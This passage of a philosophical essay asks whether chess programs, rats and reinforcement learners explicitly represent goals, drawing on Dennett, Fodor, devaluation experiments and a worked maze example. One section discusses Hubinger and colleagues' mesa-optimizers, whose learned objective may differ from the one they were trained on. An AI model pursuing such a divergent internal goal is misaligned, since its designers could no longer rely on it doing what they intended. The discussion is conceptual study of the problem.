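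Cummins assumes that Dennett had in mind a program that never constructs this goal, and he describes several ways its queen could still come out early. In one, the order in which the program does things carries information. For example, if a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply, then when it reaches the capacitors it has the information that the power supply is fine, though it may not have recorded this anywhere. Similarly, a chess program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if no weaker piece has an acceptable move. Its designer meant this to keep the queen at home, but he also tuned the scoring for later stages of the game, where aggressive moves are good. Few early moves by weaker pieces are aggressive enough to be acceptable, so the program keeps turning to its queen.

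The program's opponents may also partly explain why it brings its queen out early. Cummins imagines a program with weak tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents frustrate these tactics until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal, he remarks. He compares the program to directions such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". A visitor can follow these to his house even though they don't state where it is, but they stop working if the car moves. Similarly, the program might not bring its queen out early against weaker players.

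More surprisingly, Cummins denies that a program would believe it should deploy its queen early even if its code *did* contain that instruction. The program would execute the instruction but wouldn't represent it, any more than a rubber band represents the rule that it should stretch when pulled. The program does represent the position on the board. It keeps a record of where the pieces are, uses this record as a premise in further reasoning, and updates it when the opponent moves. It can't use or update the instruction in these ways. On a general-purpose computer, the instruction may also be stored in a file, but a separate program, the interpreter, reads that file to run the chess program.

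Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, prefers to describe the program as having a tacit desire. On his account, a system tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring the outcome about and no internal state whose function is to activate that trait at the right time. People already talk this way about simple organisms. If a fungus tightens a loop around a roundworm that brushes against it, we might say that the fungus wants to eat the worm. The reference to functions keeps the account from applying too widely. Planets follow Kepler's laws, but their movements have no function, so planets do not tacitly believe the laws.

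However, the same restriction seems to exclude the queen example. In the version Chandler borrows from Cummins, the designer was trying to prevent early queen moves, and they occurred as a side effect. Chandler assumes instead that someone designed the program to make them. A side effect is not a function, so on Chandler's own definition the program has only a tendency to bring its queen out early, not a tacit desire to do so.

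### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the rules of a mental process from the things the process works on. His slogan was "No intentional causation without explicit representation", but Steiner (2005) explains in *Mental Explicitness* that Fodor applied it only to the things the process works on. When a pocket calculator adds 7 and 5, it needs states that stand for 7 and for 5, but it does not need a statement of the rules of arithmetic, because its circuits can be wired to add.

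Fodor could therefore accept everything Dennett said about the program. The program computes over positions, possible moves and scores, so it must represent those explicitly. It would have to represent the maxim about the queen only if it consulted the maxim when choosing a move, which Dennett's program never does. The thought that it had better get its queen out never occurs in the machine, so Fodor's theory does not require the machine to represent it.

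This defence makes Fodor's claim narrower than it first appears, since people often attribute beliefs and desires where no such thought occurs. According to Chandler, Fodor handles these cases with a comparison to water. People used to call many different liquids water, and chemistry then showed that H₂O was what quenched their thirst. Fodor thinks psychology will similarly find that inner representations make explanations by belief and desire work. He treats cases with such representations as the core cases and remarks like the designer's as derivative.

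Dennett can object that the designer's remark does explain why the queen is out by the fourth move in game after game. The disagreement is about whether this is the right sort of explanation. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not *for* that reason. He thought the connection between the reason and the action was mysterious unless the reason caused the action. The program's supposed belief seems to fall short of this standard, because it sums up what the program tends to do, while the causes of any particular queen move are the ordering of the pieces, the scoring and the opponent's play.

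The difference matters to someone who wants to repair the program. If the running program contains the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, a programmer can find that entry and delete it. If the tendency comes from a scoring rule, there is no entry to delete, and changing the rule will also affect how the program plays the rest of the game. The programmer can use the designer's remark to predict the opening equally well in both cases, but not to decide which repair to attempt.

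### Why "explicit" is hard to define

Fodor's reply depends on being able to say what a system represents explicitly. In Dennett's 1982 definition, which Chandler quotes, information is explicit if a physically structured object, such as a formula, exists in the relevant place in the system, has an interpretation, and comes with a mechanism for reading it. This works well for a sentence on a page or a database entry, but it is much less clear what would count as a formula in a brain.

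David Kirsh, in "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990), described computation as making implicit information explicit. Suppose one system stores the number 5 and another stores the expression ∛125. Both have the information needed to produce a 5, but the second has to calculate the cube root first. If it also had a table of cube roots, it could look up the answer in a single step. How explicit the information is seems to depend on both what the system stores and the machinery that reads it.

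One chess program might keep a running total of its advantage in pieces and update it after every capture. Another might store only the positions of the pieces and add up their values when it needs the total. We could say that the advantage is not explicit in the second program, because the total is not written anywhere, or that it is explicit, because the program can get it almost immediately. Kirsh thought explicitness depends mostly on how quickly a system can use information. He proposed as a limit that the system should be able to read the information in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the size of the problem.

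He also tried to explain why the ordinary notion is confusing. According to Steiner, Kirsh traces the notion to written words, which have definite locations, keep their meaning when we move them, have determinate meanings, and can be grasped at once. These properties go together on a page, but in a neural network information may be easy to use without having a definite location, because the same connections also store many other things.

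Steiner objects that defining explicitness by ease of use confuses what a system can access with what is present in it. Some states deep in the visual system seem to affect behaviour although the rest of the mind cannot use them, and a fact that someone could easily recall is not yet a fact she is recalling. He proposes instead that a system represents something explicitly at a given moment if it then contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content. The structure may be spread over many neurons and may share each of them with other structures, as long as it does not overlap completely with any one of those structures. Knowledge stored in a network's connection weights usually fails this test. But philosophers such as Andy Clark, who define explicitness by ease and variety of use, would call it explicit if the network could readily use it. Two people could therefore agree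 on every fact about a trained network and still disagree about whether it explicitly represents a goal.

But they would probably agree about the move-counting program. We can work out from its scoring rule that it will bring its queen out early, but only by going through the opening and comparing the counts. The program never computes this generalization, and none of its states has the function of representing it.

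### A goal as one more premise

If the smoker in the previous section had to consider every desire that moved him, he would need infinitely many desires. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) describes a similar regress in logic. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). But he will not accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles gets him to accept a further premise (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, and suggests adding another premise, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. They can go on like this forever. The Tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and Achilles cannot give it to him by adding premises.

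Simon Blackburn applied this to action in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995). His tortoise can agree with everything Achilles says in favour of an option and still not take it. Blackburn concluded that deliberation can end in action only if the agent has something in him besides the facts and reasons he accepts. James Dreier made a related argument in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). A woman might want to catch a train and know that she must leave now, but have no motivation to leave. Giving her a second desire, to take the means to her ends, would not help, because leaving now is also the means to satisfying that desire, and her problem is that she doesn't take the means to what she desires.

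A chess program would have the same trouble. If a programmer stores DEPLOY THE QUEEN in its memory, the program will play as before until some code reads the entry and chooses moves accordingly. Storing ACT ON YOUR GOALS beside it would not help. Cummins says in a footnote that a rule in memory is not executed unless control somehow passes to it. This is also why Fodor had to accept that some rules are not represented. Steiner points out that a system that had to consult a rule before following any rule would never get started, so its hardware must carry out some rules directly.

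The regress shows that representing a goal is not enough for pursuing it, and that some of what moves any agent must be a disposition. It does not show that an agent can pursue an outcome without representing it. Suppose a program contains the entry DEPLOY THE QUEEN and code that acts on whatever the entry happens to be. If we change the entry to CASTLE EARLY, the program will play differently. The disposition to act on the entry is tacit, but the entry itself represents the goal. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires representing it can accept this, and has to give up only the stronger demand that a system represent everything that moves it. The argument also doesn't show that the disposition that ends the regress is a desire, since rubber bands have dispositions without having desires.

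### Optimizers in alignment theory

A version of this dispute reappeared in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when a trained network is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". If training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its internal function a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is the system's own goal, and it may differ from the objective used to train it.

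The definition is meant to exclude things that produce a result without searching for a way to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, because its designers did it. A network that had only learned good habits in training would not be searching either, however well it performed.

If Cummins is right, a strict reading of the definition, which requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, excludes even a conventional chess program. Such a program seems to be a clear case of an optimizer, since it searches for positions with high scores, whatever this makes it do with its queen. It represents the positions and their scores, but the scoring function is normally a piece of code, which on Cummins's view the program executes without representing. To include the program, we would have to say that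 a system explicitly represents a function whenever some identifiable part of the system computes it, which is a much weaker requirement.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that explicit representation was a tricky concept, and asked what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. This is a serious problem for the definition, because people are our best example of systems that pursue goals. Ngo also complained that the definition does not separate planners such as people from local methods such as gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights that improve its score.

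Ngo did not think that behavioural definitions were any better. Practically any behaviour maximises some function. Dennett's program, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 point to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Ngo argued that the intentional stance yields good predictions only when we already know roughly what goals to expect. The designer in Dennett's story knew chess and knew that people write chess programs to win. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a network with a trillion parameters. Behavioural definitions also work poorly for systems that try to do something and do it badly, as the program that brings its queen out early may be doing.

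Ngo instead proposed six abilities that make a system goal-directed, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
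- **Coherence:** it is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the abilities on this list, while a navigation system that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent. A conventional chess program would do well on planning, since it compares long sequences of moves by the positions they lead to and re-evaluates its plan after every reply. But it does not represent itself as part of the world, and it is not sensitive to anything beyond the end of the game.

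These criteria still require some representation, because a system that compares plans by their outcomes must represent the plans and rate them. Ngo acknowledged that he was relying on systems to represent the values of their choices, and he was unsure how much better this was than requiring them to represent an objective function. But the criteria give researchers something more definite to look for, because they can test whether a network considers future moves before they agree on what "explicit" means. Researchers have found signs of such look-ahead inside a trained chess network.

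## The rat that stops pressing the lever when the food loses its value

Outcome devaluation is the standard way to find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or out of habit. Psychologists change how much a food is worth to a rat, then see whether the rat still works for it. They test behavior because nobody can search a rat's memory for a goal the way a programmer can search a chess program for DEPLOY THE QUEEN.

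A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks as if it is trying to get the food, but a much simpler mechanism could produce the same behaviour. On a stimulus–response account, each pellet strengthens a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it, and the rat learns nothing else. The pellets would then shape the rat's behaviour as reward does when it trains a neural network, and nothing in the rat would have to represent pellets afterwards.

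### The experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this account with two foods.

1. **Training.** Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one food. They also received a second food that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.
2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, the experimenters gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with illness. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned, and for the control group it was the free food.
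3. **Test.** The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. Neither illness nor the strength of the aversion could explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and later tests confirmed that their aversions were comparably strong.

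The experimenters withheld food during the test to prevent the rats from learning anything new about pressing. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat would have pressed it, tasted something it now disliked, and pressed less the next time. That experience could weaken a simple stimulus–response connection. Without food, pressing is never followed by a bad taste, so to press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned at different times: that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

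### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used this reasoning in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990) to say when we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge of what the action causes (the belief criterion) and on the outcome's current value to the animal (the desire criterion).

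Some behaviour that looks purposeful does not meet the belief criterion. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as a chick walked towards it, and came closer if the chick walked away. The chicks generally kept chasing the bowl. Walking towards food usually gets a chick fed, but the chick's approach apparently doesn't depend on knowing what walking will bring about.

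Psychologists can measure how much an action contributes to getting an outcome. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual formula:

ΔP = p(r | a) − p(r | not a)

Here r is the reward and a is the action. If food follows one press in ten and never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenters also deliver free food in one in ten moments without a press, ΔP falls to zero, even though presses produce food as often as before. Both rats and people adjust their behaviour to ΔP, which is hard to explain if each reward simply strengthens the tendency to press.

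Liljeholm matches the reward in such formulas with desire and ΔP with a belief about means. But she argues that knowing the value of each action isn't enough for agency. Suppose one lever brings food and another brings water, and you are as hungry as you are thirsty. The levers then have equal value to you, as they would if each delivered a random mixture of food and water. After a large meal, though, you can switch to the water lever only in the first case.

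To use that difference, you need to remember what each lever brings, not just how much pressing it is worth. Adams and Dickinson's rats needed the same kind of memory. If a rat had stored only that pressing was worth a lot, becoming ill away from the lever would have given it no reason to press less.

### Long training and the search for habits

Adams reported in 1982 that long training could remove the effect. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the experimenters devalued it, but rats that had earned food with 500 presses did not. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second habitual. A habit in this sense is an action that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value, as bedtime might trigger toothbrushing in someone who no longer cares about her teeth.

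Dickinson suspected that repetition was not itself the cause. A well-trained rat presses so steadily that it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, and so loses the comparison on which ΔP depends. In a later passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, he recalled that devaluation had not affected some of the pressing in the 1981 experiment, and speculated that this pressing was habitual. The same rat may press partly to get the food and partly in response to the lever.

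Long training does not always produce habits, even in rats. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many devaluation studies have found no habits after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it right after having some.

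The evidence in people is weaker. When de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reviewed the field, they found only one experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. It had 31 participants. They reported five attempts of their own to produce the effect, the last two of which closely copied the original procedure:

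| Participants | Task | Amount of training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press keys to win pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Experimenters announced that some coins now cost points |
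| 64 | Press keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips | One day or three days | Participants ate one of the foods until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press keys to earn M&Ms or popcorn | One day or three days | Participants ate one of the foods until they wanted no more |

In the shock experiment, people responded 74 per cent less to the signal for the disconnected wrist and 2 per cent less to the other signal. The amount of training made no significant difference. In the first of the two food experiments, people who trained for three days pressed 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 times for those who trained for one day, but they were no less sensitive to devaluation. One comparison in the noise experiment favoured habits, but the group with the most training did not show the effect.

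Other researchers then repeated the original food experiment and also found no effect of training. But most participants in both groups kept pressing for the food they had just eaten, so the researchers concluded that the task produced habits after only one day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food. A participant who is full of M&Ms knows that nobody will make her eat the ones she earns during the test. She might be earning them for later, or pressing because she is bored.

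To rule this out, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Training again had no effect on the 107 people they analysed, and far fewer kept pressing. Those who misunderstood the instructions were more likely to continue.

Some studies have had positive results. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, thought that laboratory training was too short and too unlike ordinary life. They gave people a phone game, playable at any time, in which a spaceship searched for gold that was worth real money. On the third or tenth day the game's warehouse filled up, so more gold was worthless, but each visit still cost a little. The people with longer training reduced their visits less. But Gera and colleagues also scored how far each person had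 adjusted, and the average was almost the same after short and long training. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responding in about an hour, though in its first version the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants.

Someone may keep working for a devalued outcome because habit has taken over or because the devaluation failed. De Wit and colleagues mention a third possibility, that her goal-directed control is weak while her habits are no stronger than anyone else's. So persistence is poor evidence that nothing in her represents the outcome. It is much harder to explain why she would stop, with no new experience of what the action brings, unless she represented the outcome.

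### Hunger and incentive learning

A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't yet learned that the food has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, either immediately or after a delay. The rats injected immediately pressed less in a later test only if they had been allowed to taste the sugar again between the illness and the test. This suggests that the illness did not directly lower the value of the sugar.

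Balleine and Dickinson explained this in two steps. First, the illness creates an association between the sugar and nausea, which has no effect on pressing at first. The next time the rat tastes the sugar, it finds the taste bad and so learns that the sugar is worth less. They called this second step incentive learning.

Changes in hunger work in a similar way. Balleine found in 1992 that making a rat hungrier did not change how much it pressed for a food until it had eaten that food while hungry. Hunger therefore does not automatically produce a desire for a particular food. Suppose a woman has only ever eaten oatcakes after large dinners. It may not occur to her to take any on a long walk until a friend gives her one when she is hungry halfway up a hill. After that, she might pack them before leaving home, even when she isn't hungry yet.

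A rat that has been ill but hasn't tasted the sugar since is a difficult case for theories of desire. It would dislike the sugar if it got any, so on a pleasure-based theory it doesn't seem to desire the sugar. But it still works for the sugar as much as before, so it does seem to desire it on the dispositional account. Pleasure and displeasure appear to teach the rat what to want, which would be puzzling if wanting consisted only of pleasure and displeasure.

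In the 1990s, however, Robert Rescorla found that rats performed an action less often after a single pairing of its outcome with illness, even without tasting the outcome again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that the rats in their own experiments had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, while Rescorla's rats did not. Perhaps the illness immediately affected the last action before the food, while earlier actions changed only after incentive learning.

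To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Immediately after a 30-minute session with sugar as the reward, eight of the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first about as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

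Balleine and colleagues concluded that the action closest to the food depends on a Pavlovian process, in which cues associated with food directly encourage or discourage responding, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting. Until the rat tastes the sugar again, it is as ready as ever to begin the sequence but less ready to complete it. Someone applying the dispositional account would have to decide which action to use in judging whether the rat still wants the sugar.

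When the experimenters later made sugar available again, the rats that had become ill immediately soon reduced both actions. Someone who saw only that session could not have known that the illness had at first affected only one of the two actions.

### What the rat represents

The rats that passed Adams and Dickinson's test seem to have represented the food they had earned. This representation distinguished that food from the food they got for free, and it influenced how much they pressed the lever. It could also be wrong, since the lever no longer delivered any food during the test.

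It is less obvious that this was a goal representation, which would also have to steer the rat towards the food. An animal that hated pellets could know that pressing brings them. But the rat also seems to store how good the pellets are, and changing that stored value changes what it works for. Together, the two states do what a goal representation is supposed to do, even if the second is arguably descriptive too, because it records how the pellets tasted.

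Heyes and Dickinson's word "belief" may overstate what the rat knows. Perhaps the lever makes the rat think of pellets, the thought of pellets brings back a trace of nausea, and this makes the rat less likely to press. Such a chain of associations would include a representation of the pellets, but no thought that pressing *causes* pellets to arrive. The devaluation test alone cannot rule out this explanation. The effects of changing ΔP are evidence for causal knowledge, though theorists who explain behaviour by associations have tried to account for those effects too.

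The rat doesn't need to think about its own desire to behave as it does in the experiment, so the desire need not be in the foreground in Pettit and Smith's sense. The rat only needs to represent the pellets as worth getting. The need for incentive learning fits this simpler description. If a rat decided whether to press by considering how hungry it was, it is hard to see why it would first have to eat the food while hungry. So the rat seems to be in the same position as the author submitting his article.

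### What reward corresponds to in an animal

In these experiments, the psychologists choose the reward. Anyone who treats animals as reinforcement learners also has to explain what serves as reward inside the animal. The answer matters for the study of desire because people can easily assume that whatever trains an animal is also what it wants.

On Timothy Schroeder's reward theory, a rat desires pellets if representing their arrival leads its brain to strengthen whatever the rat has just done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder's argument starts from an idea he shares with Carolyn Morillo, that the brain's dopamine-releasing system is the common cause of the things we associate with desire, such as action and pleasure. Morillo identified the activity of this system with pleasure and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

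Schroeder replied that pleasure is only one of the reward system's effects. Rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on that system. He argued that the system's output amounts to a form of unconscious learning. If desires are whatever natural kind lies behind their familiar signs, they are mechanisms for this sort of learning.

The theory is attractive partly because it separates the strength of a desire from its effects at a given moment. A tired father may be less ready than usual to get up and help his daughter, but we wouldn't say he cares about her less. This is hard to explain if desire is just readiness to act.

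But the theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days even if it couldn't move, felt nothing when the sun came out, and had no inclination to do anything about the weather. Critics including Michael Bratman find this hard to accept. Schroeder can answer that scientists sometimes discover that a familiar kind of thing doesn't need its familiar features. That answer depends on the assumption that "desire" names a natural kind, as "water" does. Lauria and Deonna want philosophers to re-examine a number of dogmas about desire, including the idea that the reward system is the key to understanding it.

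The rat that has been ill but hasn't tasted the sugar again is another problem for Schroeder's theory. Getting sugar would now discourage the rat from pressing, so on his theory it seems to have already lost its desire for sugar, although it is still pressing the lever to get it. Schroeder could say that the rat is acting on an outdated estimate of what sugar is worth, but then the estimate, rather than the desire, explains what the rat does.

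Chandra Sripada gives such estimates a central place. He thinks minds contain simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour and do not require concepts, so a rat could have one without any idea of worth. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he describes the reward function as the source of an agent's basic aims. He also explains how someone can come to care about things that no infant cares about. A boy enjoys displays of athletic skill and his father's company, and through attachment the Detroit Lions, a football team, become a source of reward for him.

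Sripada argues that learning cannot revise the reward function, because the reward function determines what counts as successful learning. If an agent's reward function favours cheese over grapes, the agent may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it can't do so knowingly and competently. Adding a higher-level function that selects among reward functions would not help, because that function would be fixed too. He concludes that such agents are not truly morally responsible for what they do.

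The example of the football fan shows that the word "fixed" is less clear than it looks. If attachment can give a man something new to care about for its own sake, only the innate basis of attachment stays the same, and that may leave much of what he comes to seek undetermined. Devaluation also shows that simple values are not enough. A value attached directly to pressing would not change when a rat became ill in another cage. The value has to be attached to the pellets, and the rat has to know that pressing brings them. Sripada can accept this, since he thinks that complex reinforcement learners can plan. But then representations of outcomes explain the rat's behaviour as much as representations of value do.

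**Reward as evidence.** In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) accepts that minds represent value and asks what these representations are about. He distinguishes the reward signal from what the agent is trying to get because he sees problems with both of the usual ways of equating them.

If reward is just the innate signal produced by things like food and sex, then science and love are only means to more of that signal. The best life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal, which researchers call wireheading. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that we acquire, such as proving a theorem, we need to explain how we acquired those goals. Learning seems to require a target already, so explaining each acquired goal could require an earlier one, and so on without end.

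De Font-Reaulx himself thinks reward signals are only evidence about the target, which he calls basic value. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help us estimate how far away something is. The value we pursue is distinct from the reward signal, just as the distance we estimate is distinct from the retinal signal. Someone who stimulated her own reward system would be producing misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and could disregard it once she knew where it came from. Ordinary learning rules would still work if the signals were right on average, but they would fail if the signals were consistently misleading, for example if the real target were healthy eating and the signal only tracked sugar.

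One objection is that basic value might not exist. De Font-Reaulx replies that it only has to play a certain role in the mind, and gives the example of Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But this reply makes the comparison with sight less helpful. An illusion misleads us about distance because there is a real distance to be wrong about. If there may be no fact about basic value, it is unclear what makes a reward signal misleading. Addiction is also a difficulty, because people often crave a drug even when they know how it produces its effect.

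The rats' behavior only partly fits the theory. Tasting the sugar again gives them new evidence about its value, as de Font-Reaulx would expect. But the illness was already good evidence that the sugar was bad, and a rat that weighed its evidence well would have pressed the lever less even before tasting the sugar again.

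## A learner that stores values and a planner that stores a model

Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less because they had stored which food the lever brought, as well as how much pressing was worth. Psychologists have to infer this from the rats' behavior. In a small artificial learner, we can read every stored number, so we can check what each kind of memory does and whether any of it amounts to a goal.

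In this example, a maze has two rooms, s1 and s2. The agent starts in s1, which has two doors. Going right ends the run with a reward of 2. Going left gives no reward and leads to s2, where the only action, "go", ends the run with a reward of 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much.

### Learning values by hand

A model-free learner stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number is its estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow. After every step the learner computes an error,

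δ = R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the max picks out the best estimate there. It then adds δ, multiplied by a learning rate, to the old estimate. We can set the learning rate to 1, so that each new estimate simply replaces the old one. All estimates start at 0. Suppose the learner goes left on its first two runs and right on its third, after which we cut the reward in s2 to 0.

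| Run | Action | Error δ | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | Q(s1, left) = 0 |
| 1 | go | 10 − 0 = 10 | Q(s2, go) = 10 |
| 2 | left | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | Q(s1, left) = 9 |
| 2 | go | 10 − 10 = 0 | Q(s2, go) = 10 |
| 3 | right | 2 − 0 = 2 | Q(s1, right) = 2 |
| | *We cut the reward in s2 to 0* | | |
| 4 | left | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | Q(s1, left) = 9 |
| 4 | go | 0 − 10 = −10 | Q(s2, go) = 0 |
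| 5 | left | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | Q(s1, left) = 0 |
| 5 | go | 0 − 0 = 0 | Q(s2, go) = 0 |
| 6 | right | 2 − 2 = 0 | Q(s1, right) = 2 |

The first run does not raise the value of going left, because the learner had not yet given s2 a high value when it entered. On the second run, s2 has a high value, so the learner credits going left with nine tenths of the 10. In a longer maze, the credit would move back one more room on each run.

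A drop in reward reaches the earlier estimates at the same speed as a rise. On run 4 the learner finds nothing in s2, but by then it has already updated its estimate for the left door. It goes left once more before that estimate falls and it switches. If we had frozen the table after run 3, the learner would keep comparing 9 with 2 and going left forever.

### Planning with a model

A model-based agent, or planner, stores where each action leads and what reward it brings, and works out what to do from that. Butlin describes one such algorithm, R-Max, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). It keeps one table of expected next states and another of expected rewards, and searches through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. In the maze, it would find that going left and then taking "go" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going right is worth 2. (It has to look two steps ahead.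 If it looked only one step ahead, it would compare 0 with 2 and go right.)

If we change the planner's stored reward for "go" from 10 to 0 to reflect the cut, the same calculation gives 0 for the left door, and the planner chooses the right door on the next run, much as the rats changed their behavior after devaluation. If we leave the stored reward at 10, the planner goes left once, corrects the entry itself, and then switches to the right door.

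The line between the two designs is not always sharp. Suppose the value learner also records its latest run and replays it before the next one. After run 4, the replay would lower the value of the left door to 0, and the learner would switch as quickly as a planner that had not been told of the change. The learner has no model of the maze, but its record contains the fact that the left door leads to s2. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field struggles even to give precise definitions of "model-based" and "model-free" agents because it has no standard account of what an agent is.

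### A network that stores no values

A policy network can learn the maze without storing either values or a model. Under the update rule from the opening section, each run makes the chosen action more probable in proportion to the total reward that followed. Suppose the network begins by choosing each door half the time. A run to the left earns a discounted total of 9 and a run to the right earns 2, so a run to the left shifts the network toward the left door four and a half times as far as a run to the right shifts it toward the right door. The training algorithm discards these totals after using them, and the network stores only the resulting tendency to choose one door over the other.

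Suppose the network ends up going left 99 times in 100. If we then cut the reward in s2 to 0 and freeze the weights, it will keep going left just as often. If it is still learning, the simplest version of the rule hardly helps, because a run that earns 0 produces an update of 0, so nothing changes until the network happens to go right, which takes 100 runs on average. Practical versions usually subtract an estimate of the expected reward, so that a run that earns less than the estimate makes the action less likely. But the training program then has to store an estimate of value.

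Habits in animals may be more like this network than like the value table. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that habits need not involve any representation of expected reward, although researchers often attribute habits to model-free reinforcement learning. They add that model-free and model-based representations in the brain largely overlap, even though brain damage can separate habits from goal-directed behaviour fairly cleanly.

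### Where the goal is

The planner's entry for "go" is the best candidate for a goal representation, because it stands for a particular outcome and changing that one number changes what the planner does in s1. If ten other rooms also led to s2, the same change would alter the planner's choices in all of them. The planner also follows a rule to take the sequence with the highest total, but on Cummins's view of the chess program, it executes that rule without representing it.

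The value table has no such entry. If we raised Q(s2, go) to 1,000 and kept the rest of the table frozen, the learner would behave the same in s1, because the table doesn't record that the left door leads to s2. Changing Q(s1, left) would alter the learner's choice, but a value of 9 could reflect a reward of 9 behind the door, a reward of 10 one room further on, or any mixture that adds up to the same total.

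In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) suggest, more generously, that estimates of value can represent goals in terms of the expected outcome, meaning the amount of reward to come. They also think such states should be judged by how much reward they lead to, not by whether they describe the world correctly. The maze partly supports this. If the table had stored 5 for the left door, the estimate would have been wrong, but the learner would have done just as well, since 5 is also more than 2. After we cut the reward, however, the stored 9 is wrong in an ordinary sense, and this error explains why the learner goes left. So the table does seem to represent how much reward will follow. Someone who thinks a goal is an outcome, such as reaching s2, will say that representing the amount of reward is not enough.

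By that standard, the trained policy network has no represented goal. It tends to go left, but none of its states needs to represent a reward or the second room.

### Goals from a history of learning

Butlin would still say that the policy network's behaviour can have a goal, because for him having a goal depends on how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action, on which behaviour counts as action only if thought governs it. Dretske sets three conditions:

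- An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

For example, a bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. It pecks at some, finds that they taste good, and learns to eat them. The visual state now causes pecking because it indicates pellets. For Dretske, this is enough for the state to represent red pellets and for the bird's pecking to be an action.

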